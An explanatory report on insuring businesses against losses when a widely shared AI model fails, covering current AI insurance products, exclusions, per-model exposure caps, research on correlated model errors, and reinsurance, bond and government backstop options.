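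The insurer Mosaic sells a version for AI vendors, with initial capacity of up to 15 million US dollars, euros or Canadian dollars, according to Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re*. Capacity usually means the most an insurer will offer one client. Mosaic's underwriters pay more attention to the vendor's model and how customers use its output than to the vendor's industry. But two vendors with separate $15 million limits may both have built their products on the same provider's model.

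Munich Re also sells aiSure to deployers, covering their lost revenue, business interruption and legal damages. This version is no more like trade credit insurance than Armilla's policy is.

| Seller | Advertised maximum | What the limit applies to | Basis for the price | Does the underlying model affect the price? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armilla | $25 million, and $5 million per model | One client, and apparently one of its systems | Technical review of each system | Not known |
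| AIUC | $50 million | Probably one client | Not known, but clients need an audit | Not known |
| Testudo | $9.25 million | One client | The client's business, its use of AI and its model provider | Yes, through the choice of provider |
| Munich Re | None found | Each guarantee to a customer | Volume of use | Not known |
| Mosaic | $15 million | Probably one vendor | The vendor's model and how customers use it | Not known |

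These sellers have adopted trade credit's cap but generally not its pooled premium. *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure* (Thaler, 2025) reports that Armilla's chief executive, Karthik Ramakrishnan, says the company can estimate the probability that a model will fail without years of claims data. If Armilla can do this well, careful clients will not have to subsidize careless ones. But neither a review of one client's system nor a trace of one agent's actions can measure accumulation.

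### Several routes to the same insurer

Armilla and Testudo arrange policies, but the insurers behind them pay most or all of the claims. To get a useful total of its coverage for each shared model, an insurer would therefore need to count policies sold through agents like these as well as those it sells directly.

Chaucer backs Armilla's liability policy and performance warranty, according to Armilla's *AI Insurance*. It also provides the cyber and professional liability part of Vanguard AI, a package in which Armilla supplies the AI liability part. The package has rules for deciding which policy pays, which should prevent disputes over one client's loss. But if a provider's model fails at 50 clients, Chaucer could still receive claims through all three products.

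Identifying an insurer's exposure to even one small vendor can be difficult. Armilla and Munich Re both present MKIII, which sells a loan-approval model to credit unions, as an example of their warranty cover. It is unclear from their public descriptions whether the two companies share one contract or have separate ones.

### Fifty-five threats and 26 products

Leung and colleagues tried to map the whole market in the first half of 2026. They listed 55 threats, such as invented answers and deepfake fraud, and compared them with 14 AI insurance products, six older kinds of policy and six exclusions. For each of the 1,430 combinations, three people independently judged whether the insurer covered the threat, excluded it, left it unclear or took no public position. The team used language models to help find documents and check for consistency, but people made the final decisions. If the three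 still disagreed after discussion, they chose the more cautious answer.

The researchers relied on public statements, mainly insurers' web pages and press releases, filed policy forms and news reports. If a product page named a threat, they counted it as covered without seeing the contract. They marked a claim as unclear if it appeared in only one news report.

| Public position | Combinations | Share of all combinations |
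|---|---|---|
| Covered | 243 | 17.0% |
| Unclear | 127 | 8.9% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% |
| None found | 969 | 67.8% |

Insurers claimed to cover the threat in 52.7% of the 461 combinations where they took a position. Leung and colleagues treat this as an upper bound because insurers can advertise more than their contracts cover. The figure also depends heavily on which products they chose. AI insurance products made up 14 of the 26 items (54%), so it is not surprising that most positions were "covered". A start-up's policy also counts as much as the entire market for standard cyber insurance.

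The covered share also depends on how broadly a widely available exclusion for generative AI is read. The researchers counted it as ruling out only three threats, although they acknowledge that its wording could exclude many more. They judged that a broader exclusion by the insurer W. R. Berkley rules out 39. If the generative AI exclusion did the same and nothing else changed, the covered share would fall to about 49%.

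The number of threats an insurer claims to cover is also a poor measure of protection. AIUC's policy covers 44 of the 55 threats in this coding and aiSure covers only 12, but aiSure has a much longer record. A companion study matched the threats with 3,054 publicly reported AI incidents and found little relationship between how often a threat occurred and how many products covered it. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, although no incident in the data involved it. Drift is easy to miss, so the lack of public reports does not mean it is rare.

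For a portfolio with a shared model, the most important threat on the list is the concentration of deployers on a few providers. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers the combined loss across insurers if a provider's failure led hundreds of deployers to claim. A single deployer might still win a claim after such a failure, because AIUC's policy and standard cyber policies, among others, don't make clear whether they cover it. Reinsurance contracts are usually private, so some reinsurers may already bear part of the combined risk, perhaps without knowing it.

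### AI cover hidden in older policies

Most of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from silent cover, meaning policies that neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI risks. Silent cover resembles a pooled premium because firms that use AI heavily pay the same as similar firms that hardly use it. But unlike trade credit insurers, insurers providing silent cover don't know what risks they are pooling.

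Insurers may also overestimate how well these clients manage AI risk. Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their policyholders managed it adequately, while only one in five businesses in a separate Deloitte survey reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Trout and colleagues call this "a significant disconnect". The surveys asked different people different questions, so the true gap could be smaller.

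Some insurers are willing to cover AI through ordinary policies. Chubb describes AI as "a multiplier of existing insured perils". Covering AI this way saves the client from needing another policy, but it spreads the claims from one faulty model across the insurer's departments.

Insurers made a similar mistake with cyberattacks. After the NotPetya malware caused large losses in 2017, they found they might have to pay under policies written for other risks. Lloyd's then told insurers to state clearly whether their property policies covered such attacks. Trout and colleagues want regulators to set a deadline for ending silent AI cover too.

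### The exclusions for generative AI

In January 2026, US insurers gained a standard way to exclude generative AI from general liability policies, which mainly cover injuries to other people and damage to their property. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms and is part of the data company Verisk, published three optional exclusions. W. R. Berkley and several other insurers filed their own. Regulators have approved over 80% of such forms, according to Trout and colleagues.

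Under such an exclusion, the pharmacy whose chatbot encouraged a customer to stop taking a drug would itself have to pay for any injury, unless another policy covered the claim.

The standard exclusion defines generative AI as a system that learns from data and can create content or responses. That includes both a program that drafts emails and an agent that moves money, although the agent can cause far larger losses. The exclusion also applies to harm "arising out of" generative AI, a phrase that could be read very broadly. If an employee used a chatbot to draft assembly instructions for a ladder and a customer fell, the insurer could argue that the exclusion applied.

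There were 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force by August 2026 (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). In September, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that thousands of general liability policies contained the standard version. That is few for a country with millions of businesses, but the records may cover only part of the market.

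Rosanes also reports that no "admitted" product replaces the lost cover. An admitted insurer has a state licence, and if it fails, a state fund usually pays at least some of its claims. Several of the specialist AI policies lack that protection, so a client that buys one may recover less if the insurer goes bankrupt.

Many clients may not realize that they need replacement cover. Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP sells underwriters evidence for pricing AI, says insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. Hinton (2026) says in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* that many companies have lost cover without ever buying an AI policy. Kenneally, Armilla and Testudo all have something to sell when they warn about exclusions, but the approved forms and the records of their use support the claim that exclusions are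 spreading.

### Excluding a provider's failure

An exclusion for all generative AI removes cover for much more than accumulation risk. Trout and colleagues recommend a narrower exclusion for AI policies. It would apply only to losses caused by a failure of the provider's model, such as an outage, a defect or a made-up answer that originated in the model. The deployer would still be covered for losses caused by its own software, instructions or data.

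Protection against invented answers is one of the main reasons to buy an AI policy, and Armilla lists them among the errors it covers. If an insurer excluded every invented answer that began in the provider's model, its policy might rarely help the deployer paying for it. The insurer could instead exclude only failures that hit many deployers at once, and still cover an isolated mistake like Air Canada's. It would then have to define "many" and find out what had happened to other insurers' clients.

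Proving the cause would be difficult under either version. Trout and colleagues suggest that investigators send the original question to the provider's model without the deployer's software and see whether the error recurs. The investigators would also check the deployer's instructions and the information its software gave the model.

Suppose an investigator sends the question to the model 100 times and gets the wrong answer 20 times, then repeats the test with the deployer's instructions added and gets it 60 times. The model and the instructions both contributed to the error, so the contract has to specify what share of the blame triggers the exclusion. The provider may also have replaced the model before the investigator can test it, as OpenAI did within days of its faulty GPT-4o update. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that insurers could not enforce the exclusion without good records,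 and that few claims would be large enough to justify a full investigation.

### The case for and against exclusion as a temporary measure

Trout and colleagues call exclusions and low limits "blunt (but effective)" and think they are reasonable in a young market. If the insurer in the invented portfolio excluded the shared failure, its tail loss would fall from $610 million to about $40 million. With the same 8% return on capital, the pooled premium would fall from $168,000 to about $40,000 per deployer.

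Each user of the shared model would then save $128,000 a year in premiums and take on an uninsured loss averaging $25,000 a year. A large bank might accept that trade. It would also have a stronger reason to keep a second provider ready or check the model's answers, because it would bear the loss from a failure.

But the $25,000 average comes from a one-in-200 chance each year of losing $5 million, which could bankrupt a small firm and leave its injured customers with nothing. The firm could try to recover the money from the model's provider, but Leung and colleagues describe providers' promises to compensate their customers as narrow. Providers will not accept unlimited liability for everything deployers do with their models.

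Exclusions can also disrupt business when contracts require the excluded cover. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many insurers excluded terrorism, and borrowers could no longer meet the insurance requirements in their loans. Trout and colleagues write that this halted major construction projects until the government intervened. Similarly, if insurers exclude AI, a deployer whose lender or customer requires AI cover could be forced to stop using a model.

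Exclusions may not be temporary, mainly because an insurer learns little from losses it doesn't cover. Without claims from provider failures, it will have no better basis for pricing that risk in five years than it has today. Trout and colleagues warn that exclusions are an exit from the market "with no clear path to re-entry". Many cyber insurers still exclude infrastructure failures, decades after the first cyber policies.

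An insurer could cover provider failures up to a small limit and raise the limit as it learned more from real claims. With a limit of $250,000 per deployer, the 120 simultaneous losses in the invented portfolio would cost the insurer $30 million instead of $600 million, but each deployer would still bear 95% of its $5 million loss.

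## Moving the cap from the deployer to the shared model

An insurer that excludes provider failures, or covers them only up to a small limit, leaves deployers with most of the loss. It could instead keep its $5 million limits and insure fewer users of each model. Trade credit insurers already ration cover like this when they add up their limits on one buyer across all its suppliers, and an AI insurer would do the same for each model across the deployers that use it.

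### How a per-model cap works

A per-model cap is the most an insurer is willing to lose, across all its policies, from the failure of one shared model. To apply it, the insurer adds up the limits of every deployer that uses the model, then multiplies the total by the share of those deployers it expects to claim together. The result must not exceed the cap, K:

share claiming together × sum of limits on the model's users ≤ K

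In the invented portfolio, each deployer has a $5 million limit and a shared failure hits half of the model's users. If the insurer sets K at $150 million, it can offer $300 million of limits on the model, enough for 60 of the 240 deployers it currently covers.

The effect on the rest of the business depends on whether the insurer replaces the other 180 deployers, and with whom. If 60% of new customers still use the main model, the insurer reaches the cap at 100 deployers and $500 million of total limits, a quarter of what it had. It could instead turn away only the 180 and keep all 160 deployers on other models. Or it could look for new customers until it had 50 deployers on each of eight models, where each model has a 1% yearly chance of a failure that hits half its users. The table compares these portfolios, assuming that different models fail independently and that investors still want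 an 8% return on their capital.

| | No per-model cap | Same mix, smaller portfolio | Extra users turned away | Eight equal models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployers | 400 | 100 | 220 | 400 |
| Users of the largest model | 240 | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Total limits | $2 billion | $500 million | $1.1 billion | $2 billion |
| Tail loss | $610 million | $150 million | $160 million | $150 million |
| Pooled premium per deployer | $168,000 | $166,000 | $104,000 | $76,000 |

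Shrinking the portfolio hardly changes the premium per dollar of cover, because a shared failure still costs about 30% of total limits. An insurer with $200 million could now survive the failure, but it would have much less cover to sell. The premium falls substantially only when the cap changes the mix of models.

The insurer has limited control over that mix. If w is the main model's share of the portfolio, total limits cannot exceed K divided by the product of w and the share claiming together. With w at 23%, the leading model's share of spending in Ramp's August data, the insurer could offer about $1.3 billion in limits. That is much more than $500 million, but still a third less than the insurer offered before.

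The insurer also has to guess what share of deployers will claim together. If it assumes half and the failure hits 80%, its 60 deployers will cost it $240 million instead of $150 million. To be certain of staying within K, it would have to assume that every deployer will claim, and it could then accept only 30. Trade credit insurers do count nearly the full limit on a buyer, because a bankrupt buyer usually stops paying all its suppliers.

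With 240 deployers competing for 60 places, the insurer could pick those with the best safeguards or raise the price until only 60 still want cover. Some deployers would probably switch to a less popular model because it would be easier to insure. That would spread the risk but could also increase ordinary claims. If all 180 deployers without a place moved to models with a 2% chance of a loss instead of 1%, expected losses across the market would rise by $9 million a year.

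### A precedent in bank regulation

Bank regulators also had to decide when several customers count as one risk. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Large exposures*, an international standard, limits a bank's exposure to any one borrower to 25% of its Tier 1 capital, which is mainly shareholders' money. Borrowers count as one if the failure of any of them would very likely cause the rest to fail. At 25%, a K of $150 million would suit an insurer with $600 million of capital.

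The committee's main capital rules assume that a bank's portfolio consists of countless tiny loans, the condition under which Gordy proved that a bank can set capital one loan at a time. Real portfolios can contain large exposures, so the committee added a separate limit on them.

Banks must group borrowers if one controls another or if they depend on each other economically. For example, a landlord and a tenant may belong together if the tenant pays at least half of the landlord's income. Two firms may also belong together if they get most of their funding from the same source and could not replace it if it failed. This last test is close to what an insurer of deployers needs if we replace "funding" with "AI model".

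Copying the Basel rule word for word would still work badly. Banks have to look for economic links between borrowers only when their exposure to a single borrower exceeds 5% of Tier 1 capital. For an insurer with $600 million of capital, the threshold would be $30 million. None of its deployers has a limit above $5 million, so all 240 of them could use the same model without the insurer having to check. The threshold saves banks from investigating small loans, but accumulation in AI insurance comes from many small policies.

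The rule also lets a bank leave a borrower out of a group if that borrower could find another partner in time. An insurer might likewise leave out a deployer with a tested backup model. That makes sense for outages but not for wrong answers, which a backup does little to prevent.

Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1728* (2024), clients linked only by common geographical or sectoral factors do not form a group. Two hotels in the same town would stay separate even though a bad summer could ruin both. A defect in one provider's model seems closer to the failure of a shared lender than to a bad summer, because it starts at one identifiable firm. A weakness common to all language models is much more like a bad summer, and grouping deployers by model would not contain the losses.

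These EU rules now apply directly in every member state, as the EU's banking regulator confirmed in April (EBA, 2026). But banks don't always add up the exposures even when they find a connection, according to a paper from the BIS, which hosts the Basel Committee. An AI insurer would have a harder time than a bank finding the connections.

### Counting a model's users

A deployer that buys AI through a software vendor may not know which model it depends on, and the vendor can switch models at any time. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a proposal from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this lack of information the most basic obstacle to insuring AI. It cites a 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's market, which found that insurers collect little data on how clients use AI.

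Suppose the insurer knows of 60 deployers on the main model and believes it has reached the cap exactly. If another 40 of its clients use the model through vendors' products, a failure that hits half of the 100 will cost it $250 million. The insurer could require clients to name their vendors and then ask those vendors which models they use, but it would have to keep asking.

AXA XL has largely avoided the problem. CSIS reports that AXA XL's generative AI cover, an addition to a cyber policy, protects companies that develop or deploy their own models but excludes users of outside services such as ChatGPT. AXA XL can inspect companies with their own models more easily, but most businesses that use AI don't have their own.

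Even a complete list of clients' models would go out of date. Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic's share of enterprise spending on model access rose from 40% to 55% in a year. If the number of clients using the most common model grew at the same rate, from 60 to about 82, the expected cost of a failure would rise from $150 million to about $206 million without the insurer selling any new policies. Unless its policies let it cancel cover, the insurer would have to wait for renewals or buy more reinsurance to reduce its exposure.

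The insurer must also decide what counts as one model. If each version has its own cap, a defect shared by two versions with 60 users each can cost the insurer $300 million. If all of a provider's models share one cap, the insurer can accept only 60 of that provider's customers, even though a fault in a small, fast model may not appear in the provider's largest one. The insurer could set two limits, as trade credit insurers do with corporate groups, allowing $250 million for a provider and no more than $150 million of that for any one family of models.

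The right grouping also depends on the kind of failure. A faulty update may affect only deployers that receive updates automatically, while a failure of the provider's servers could affect all its customers. An outage at a cloud company could stop models from several providers at once. Trout and colleagues add that when a provider retires a popular model, the risks of many businesses may change together. So the insurer needs several overlapping totals, and a deployer may count toward all of them.

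When a deployer uses more than one model, any of them could cause a $5 million loss, so the insurer has to count the full limit against each model's cap. If every client uses the same two models, the insurer can accept only 60 clients, the same number as if they all used one model. The cap would then discourage deployers from keeping a backup model, which is a sensible precaution. The insurer could reduce this effect by setting a lower limit for losses caused by the backup. With a $1 million limit, each deployer would use a fifth as much of the backup model's cap.

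### Deciding what counts as one event

The insurer can apply a per-model cap by refusing to insure additional users of a model, so the cap requires no new wording in clients' policies. But the insurer needs a definition of a model failure once it tries to pass the excess loss to someone else.

Suppose a reinsurer agrees to pay losses above $150 million from any one event. A provider releases a faulty update, withdraws it, then releases a new version two weeks later with the same fault. Each release causes 30 losses of $5 million each. If the two releases count as one event under the contract, the losses total $300 million and the reinsurer pays $150 million. If they count as two events, the reinsurer pays nothing, because neither event's losses exceed $150 million.

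Leung and colleagues explain why hurricanes are easier to insure than model failures in this respect. A hurricane has a name, comes from outside the insured firms, and does more damage as its wind speed rises. A model failure may begin with an unannounced change in the model's behaviour, and it has no agreed scale of severity.

Trout and colleagues want contracts to specify a unifying factor, which could be the model version, the underlying defect or a period of time. A version is easy to identify, but a defect can survive into the next version. The defect is closer to the real cause, but the provider may be the only party able to prove that two errors come from the same defect. A fixed period would settle disputes quickly, though it could split a slow failure into several events.

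Vague policy wording can lead to costly disputes. The drug company Merck and its insurers fought over about $1.4 billion of losses from the 2017 NotPetya attack because the insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied. CSIS recounts that Merck won on appeal in 2023 and the parties settled in January 2024, the day before New Jersey's highest court was to hear the case. A dispute about whether thousands of wrong answers count as one event could delay payments to hundreds of companies rather than one.

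### Whether different models make the same mistakes

The portfolio of eight models had a tail loss of only $150 million because the models failed independently. If they tend to fail together, the insurer can stay within every per-model cap and still lose far more.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tests for this in three datasets. One has 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, another has 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions, and the third has 20 models' ratings of how well 60 résumés suited 30 jobs. For each pair of models, the researchers took the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong and calculated how often the two models chose the same wrong answer.

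| Data | Agreement when both were wrong | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 349 models | 42% | 13% |
| 71 models | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more, by about 7 percentage points in the larger group and 2 in the smaller one. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. The best models therefore seem to make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

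Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to pick a quarter of the applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the choices had been independent. The employers were filling the same job, so some weak applicants deserved to be rejected everywhere, but the gap is large. An insurer covering these employers for discrimination could face several claims from one rejected applicant, even though the employers used different models.

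Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier work. All three models are now old. Part of the correlation is also unavoidable, since two sensible forecasters who both say 30% will be wrong by the same amount whatever happens.

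Copies of a single model do not always err together either. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of agents running on the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, which made ten such agents equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Because the correlation was below 1, the result weakly supports the assumption that a defect in a model will leave many of its users unaffected, although the experiment did not involve a defect.

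Choosing deployers whose models come from different makers does surprisingly little to reduce an insurer's shared losses, according to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026). The study covered 15 models from five families and counted how often two models both accepted the same false claim. It judged acceptance by the models' written answers and by probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity.

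With one kind of probe, the average correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%, although the correlation again fell. The reason is in the formula for the chance that two models both fail:

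p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. A less correlated model can share more errors if it makes more errors overall. Pairs in the study ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models mattered much more than whether their makers differed.

The same formula shows how correlation could undermine a per-model cap. Suppose the insurer has 60 deployers on each of two models, and each model has a 1% chance of failing in a year. If the models are independent, the chance that both fail in the same year is 0.01%. With a correlation of 0.26, the chance is 0.27%, or 27 times as high. With a correlation of 0.77, it is about 0.77%. That is above the 0.5% threshold, so the two models' combined loss of $300 million becomes part of the tail loss, even though the insurer kept within both caps.

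With more than two models, even correct pairwise correlations would not be enough. Suppose three models each get two out of four questions wrong, and every pair has exactly one wrong answer in common. All three might miss the same question, or no question might be missed by all three. The correlations are identical in both cases, but an insurer that covers users of all three models would much prefer the second.

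Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems and found that all of them got the same 17 wrong, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2.1%. Chen compares this error to the pricing of CDOs before 2008, when similar formulas underestimated how often many loans would fail together. The comparison is apt, but with only 17 such problems, a handful of faulty questions could account for much of the gap.

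*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) gives the best reason for caution about all these results. Two students can both miss the hardest question on an exam without copying from each other. Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two multiple-choice collections that Kim and colleagues had used, but allowed some questions to be harder than others. Most of the excess correlations shrank, and some became slightly negative.

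But their method can also hide a real similarity. When they included only OpenAI's models, the correlation between those models almost disappeared, because any question that all of them missed counted as hard. The correlation reappeared as they added other companies' models. They conclude that the data cannot show which explanation is right. The two papers share an author, Nikhil Garg.

The dispute over whether models make the same errors because of similar training or because the tasks are difficult matters less to an insurer than to a computer scientist. If every model gives bad advice on a difficult area of tax law, the claims arrive together either way. The cause does affect the remedy, because if it is difficulty, the insurer should limit how many deployers use AI for the hardest tasks, whichever models they use.

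These experiments all measure lasting weaknesses, not whether two providers would release a faulty update in the same week. The GPT-4o update and the Fable 5 suspension each began at one provider. A per-model cap therefore remains useful against sudden failures like these, and the 0.77 correlation between forecasting errors almost certainly overstates how closely such failures are linked across providers.

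The cap gives much less protection against a weakness that many models share. If such a weakness caused losses at 10% of the deployers in the portfolio of eight models, each model would account for five losses, or $25 million, but the insurer would lose $200 million in total, more than it was willing to lose on any single model. The insurer would also need a cap on its total exposure to AI, just as Solvency II has one capital charge for large defaults and another for recessions.

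### Who could carry the rest

If the insurer covers only 60 of the main model's 240 users, the other 180 still want $900 million of cover. A failure that hits half of them would cost $450 million. Three rival insurers with the same cap could take 60 each, and every deployer would be covered. But if all four insurers bought reinsurance from one company, that company could still face much of the $600 million loss.

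Leung and colleagues compare six ways to deal with losses too large for ordinary insurers. The table lists these methods in the order the researchers expect them to develop and shows how likely each is to make the protected firms careless.

| Method | What would start a payment or a switch | Risk of carelessness |
|---|---|---|
| Promises by providers to compensate customers | A customer's claim under its contract | Low |
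| A second model supplier for each deployer | An outage, a broken service promise or a failed test | Low, if the backup really works |
| An insurer owned by its members | Members' claims | Moderate |
| A reinsurance pool | Total claims from a named provider's failure | Moderate |
| Catastrophe bonds | An outage, a withdrawn model or a set level of claims | Low |
| Government cover | An official decision and a set level of losses | Highest |

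#### Providers and member-owned insurers

Providers seem the natural choice because they cause the shared failure and can do the most to prevent it, but their current contracts leave nearly all the loss with customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees that customer paid in the previous 12 months, according to CSIS, and other large providers offer similar terms. A deployer that pays $200,000 a year and loses $5 million would recover at most 4%. Providers do protect customers against some copyright claims, but not against claims for injury, discrimination or fraud.

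Providers might also be unable to pay more. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, half of what the shared failure would cost this one hypothetical insurer. Anthropic's IPO filing warned of a similar shortfall in a catastrophe. If providers accepted full liability, the accumulated risk would move from insurers to them, and customers would depend for payment on the firm whose model had just failed.

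Deployers could form their own insurer instead. In the United States, a risk retention group is a liability insurer owned by the firms it covers. Its members pay for routine losses together and buy outside protection against large ones. Leung and colleagues think this could work in industries where firms use AI in similar ways.

But firms that use AI in similar ways may also use the same model. Suppose all 240 users of the main model form a group and pay in $250,000 each. If a shared failure occurs in the first year, the group has $60 million to pay $600 million in claims. It could ask each member for another $2.25 million, including the 120 that had no loss, but many of them would rather leave than pay.

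Trout and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for the companies that develop frontier models. They point to nuclear power, where specialist insurers employed engineers and inspected plants. By the 1970s, these insurers rated the risk quite accurately despite having little data. Such inspections could be the best argument for a group of this kind. But because there are so few large developers, each would have to share sensitive information with its closest competitors and help pay for their failures.

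#### Reinsurance pools and catastrophe bonds

In a reinsurance pool, many insurers share the losses from one kind of risk. Britain created one for terrorism, Pool Re, in 1993, after IRA bombs in London drove reinsurers out of the market. An attack usually damages one area, so insurers with few policies there can help cover the losses of those with many.

A failed model could affect every member of a pool equally. If ten insurers with identical hypothetical portfolios share their losses, the failure costs them $6 billion in total, and each still pays $600 million. A pool would help if its members depended on different models or if it built up reserves over many quiet years. Leung and colleagues add that deciding who should belong would be hard, and that a pool would need rules to stop insurers from bringing in only their worst risks.

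The insurer could raise $450 million from investors by selling catastrophe bonds and keep the money in a safe account. Investors would receive interest each year and get their money back when the bonds matured, unless a model failure occurred first. In that case the insurer would use the money to pay claims. Because it would already hold the cash, it would not depend on the investors' ability to pay.

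The bond needs a trigger that investors can check. If it paid whenever a provider withdrew a model for more than a week, the Fable 5 suspension would have triggered it, though no resulting insurance claim is publicly known. A bond that paid whenever a provider restored an earlier version would have paid out after the GPT-4o update, also without any known claims. Slightly wrong tax advice given over three months might cost the insurer $100 million without triggering either bond. Leung and colleagues think this mismatch between triggers and losses is why nobody has issued such a bond.

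The bonds might also be expensive. If investors wanted 8% on $450 million plus compensation for a 1% chance of losing it all, the bonds would cost $40.5 million a year, or $225,000 for each of the 180 deployers. Investors often accept less for hurricane bonds because hurricanes have little to do with the stock market. A serious AI failure could cause losses on the bonds and on AI companies' shares on the same day, so investors who hold both might want more.

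#### Government cover

CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop, a promise to pay losses above what the private sector can bear. It would have three layers, like the system the United States created for nuclear accidents in 1957. A private layer would pay first, then a fund financed by the industry, and finally the government. CSIS takes its rough figures from Trout and colleagues, who suggest about $500 million for the private layer and tens of billions, at the low end, for the industry fund.

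Suppose the industry's layer covers up to $20 billion. If 10,000 deployers each lost $1 million, the private layer would cover $500 million and the industry's layer $9.5 billion, so taxpayers would pay nothing. If a disaster caused $100 billion of insured damage, taxpayers would pay the remaining $79.5 billion after both layers ran out. CSIS prefers this structure to the US terrorism programme of 2002. Trout and colleagues say that programme is in practice a subsidy and encourages risk-taking.

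CSIS acknowledges that the nuclear system is hard to copy. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, all at known locations and under one regulator. AI models are part of millions of business processes, so it is much less clear who should pay into the industry's layer. If only the three largest providers paid, each might owe nearly $7 billion just after one of them had suffered the worst failure in its history. CSIS wants the law to define in advance what kind of model failure qualifies, how large the losses must be and which official decides.

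Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey doubt that any of this is necessary. They argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market will develop as it did for cyber risk. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop would never pay out and cost nothing.

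Insurers that expected the government to cover the worst losses could, however, accept more users of a popular model than they otherwise would, much as the ESRB fears that trade credit insurers will rely on another rescue. The government could reduce this danger by refusing to cover any insurer that exceeded a per-model cap, but it would need records of who uses which model, and insurers lack those records today.

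CSIS recommends collecting data on AI incidents before Congress sets the terms, since nobody yet knows how large the layers should be. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI systems, sponsored the CSIS research and employs one of Trout's co-authors, so the two proposals are not fully independent. Waiting for data is still sensible, though the first serious failure of a shared model could happen before the backstop is in place.
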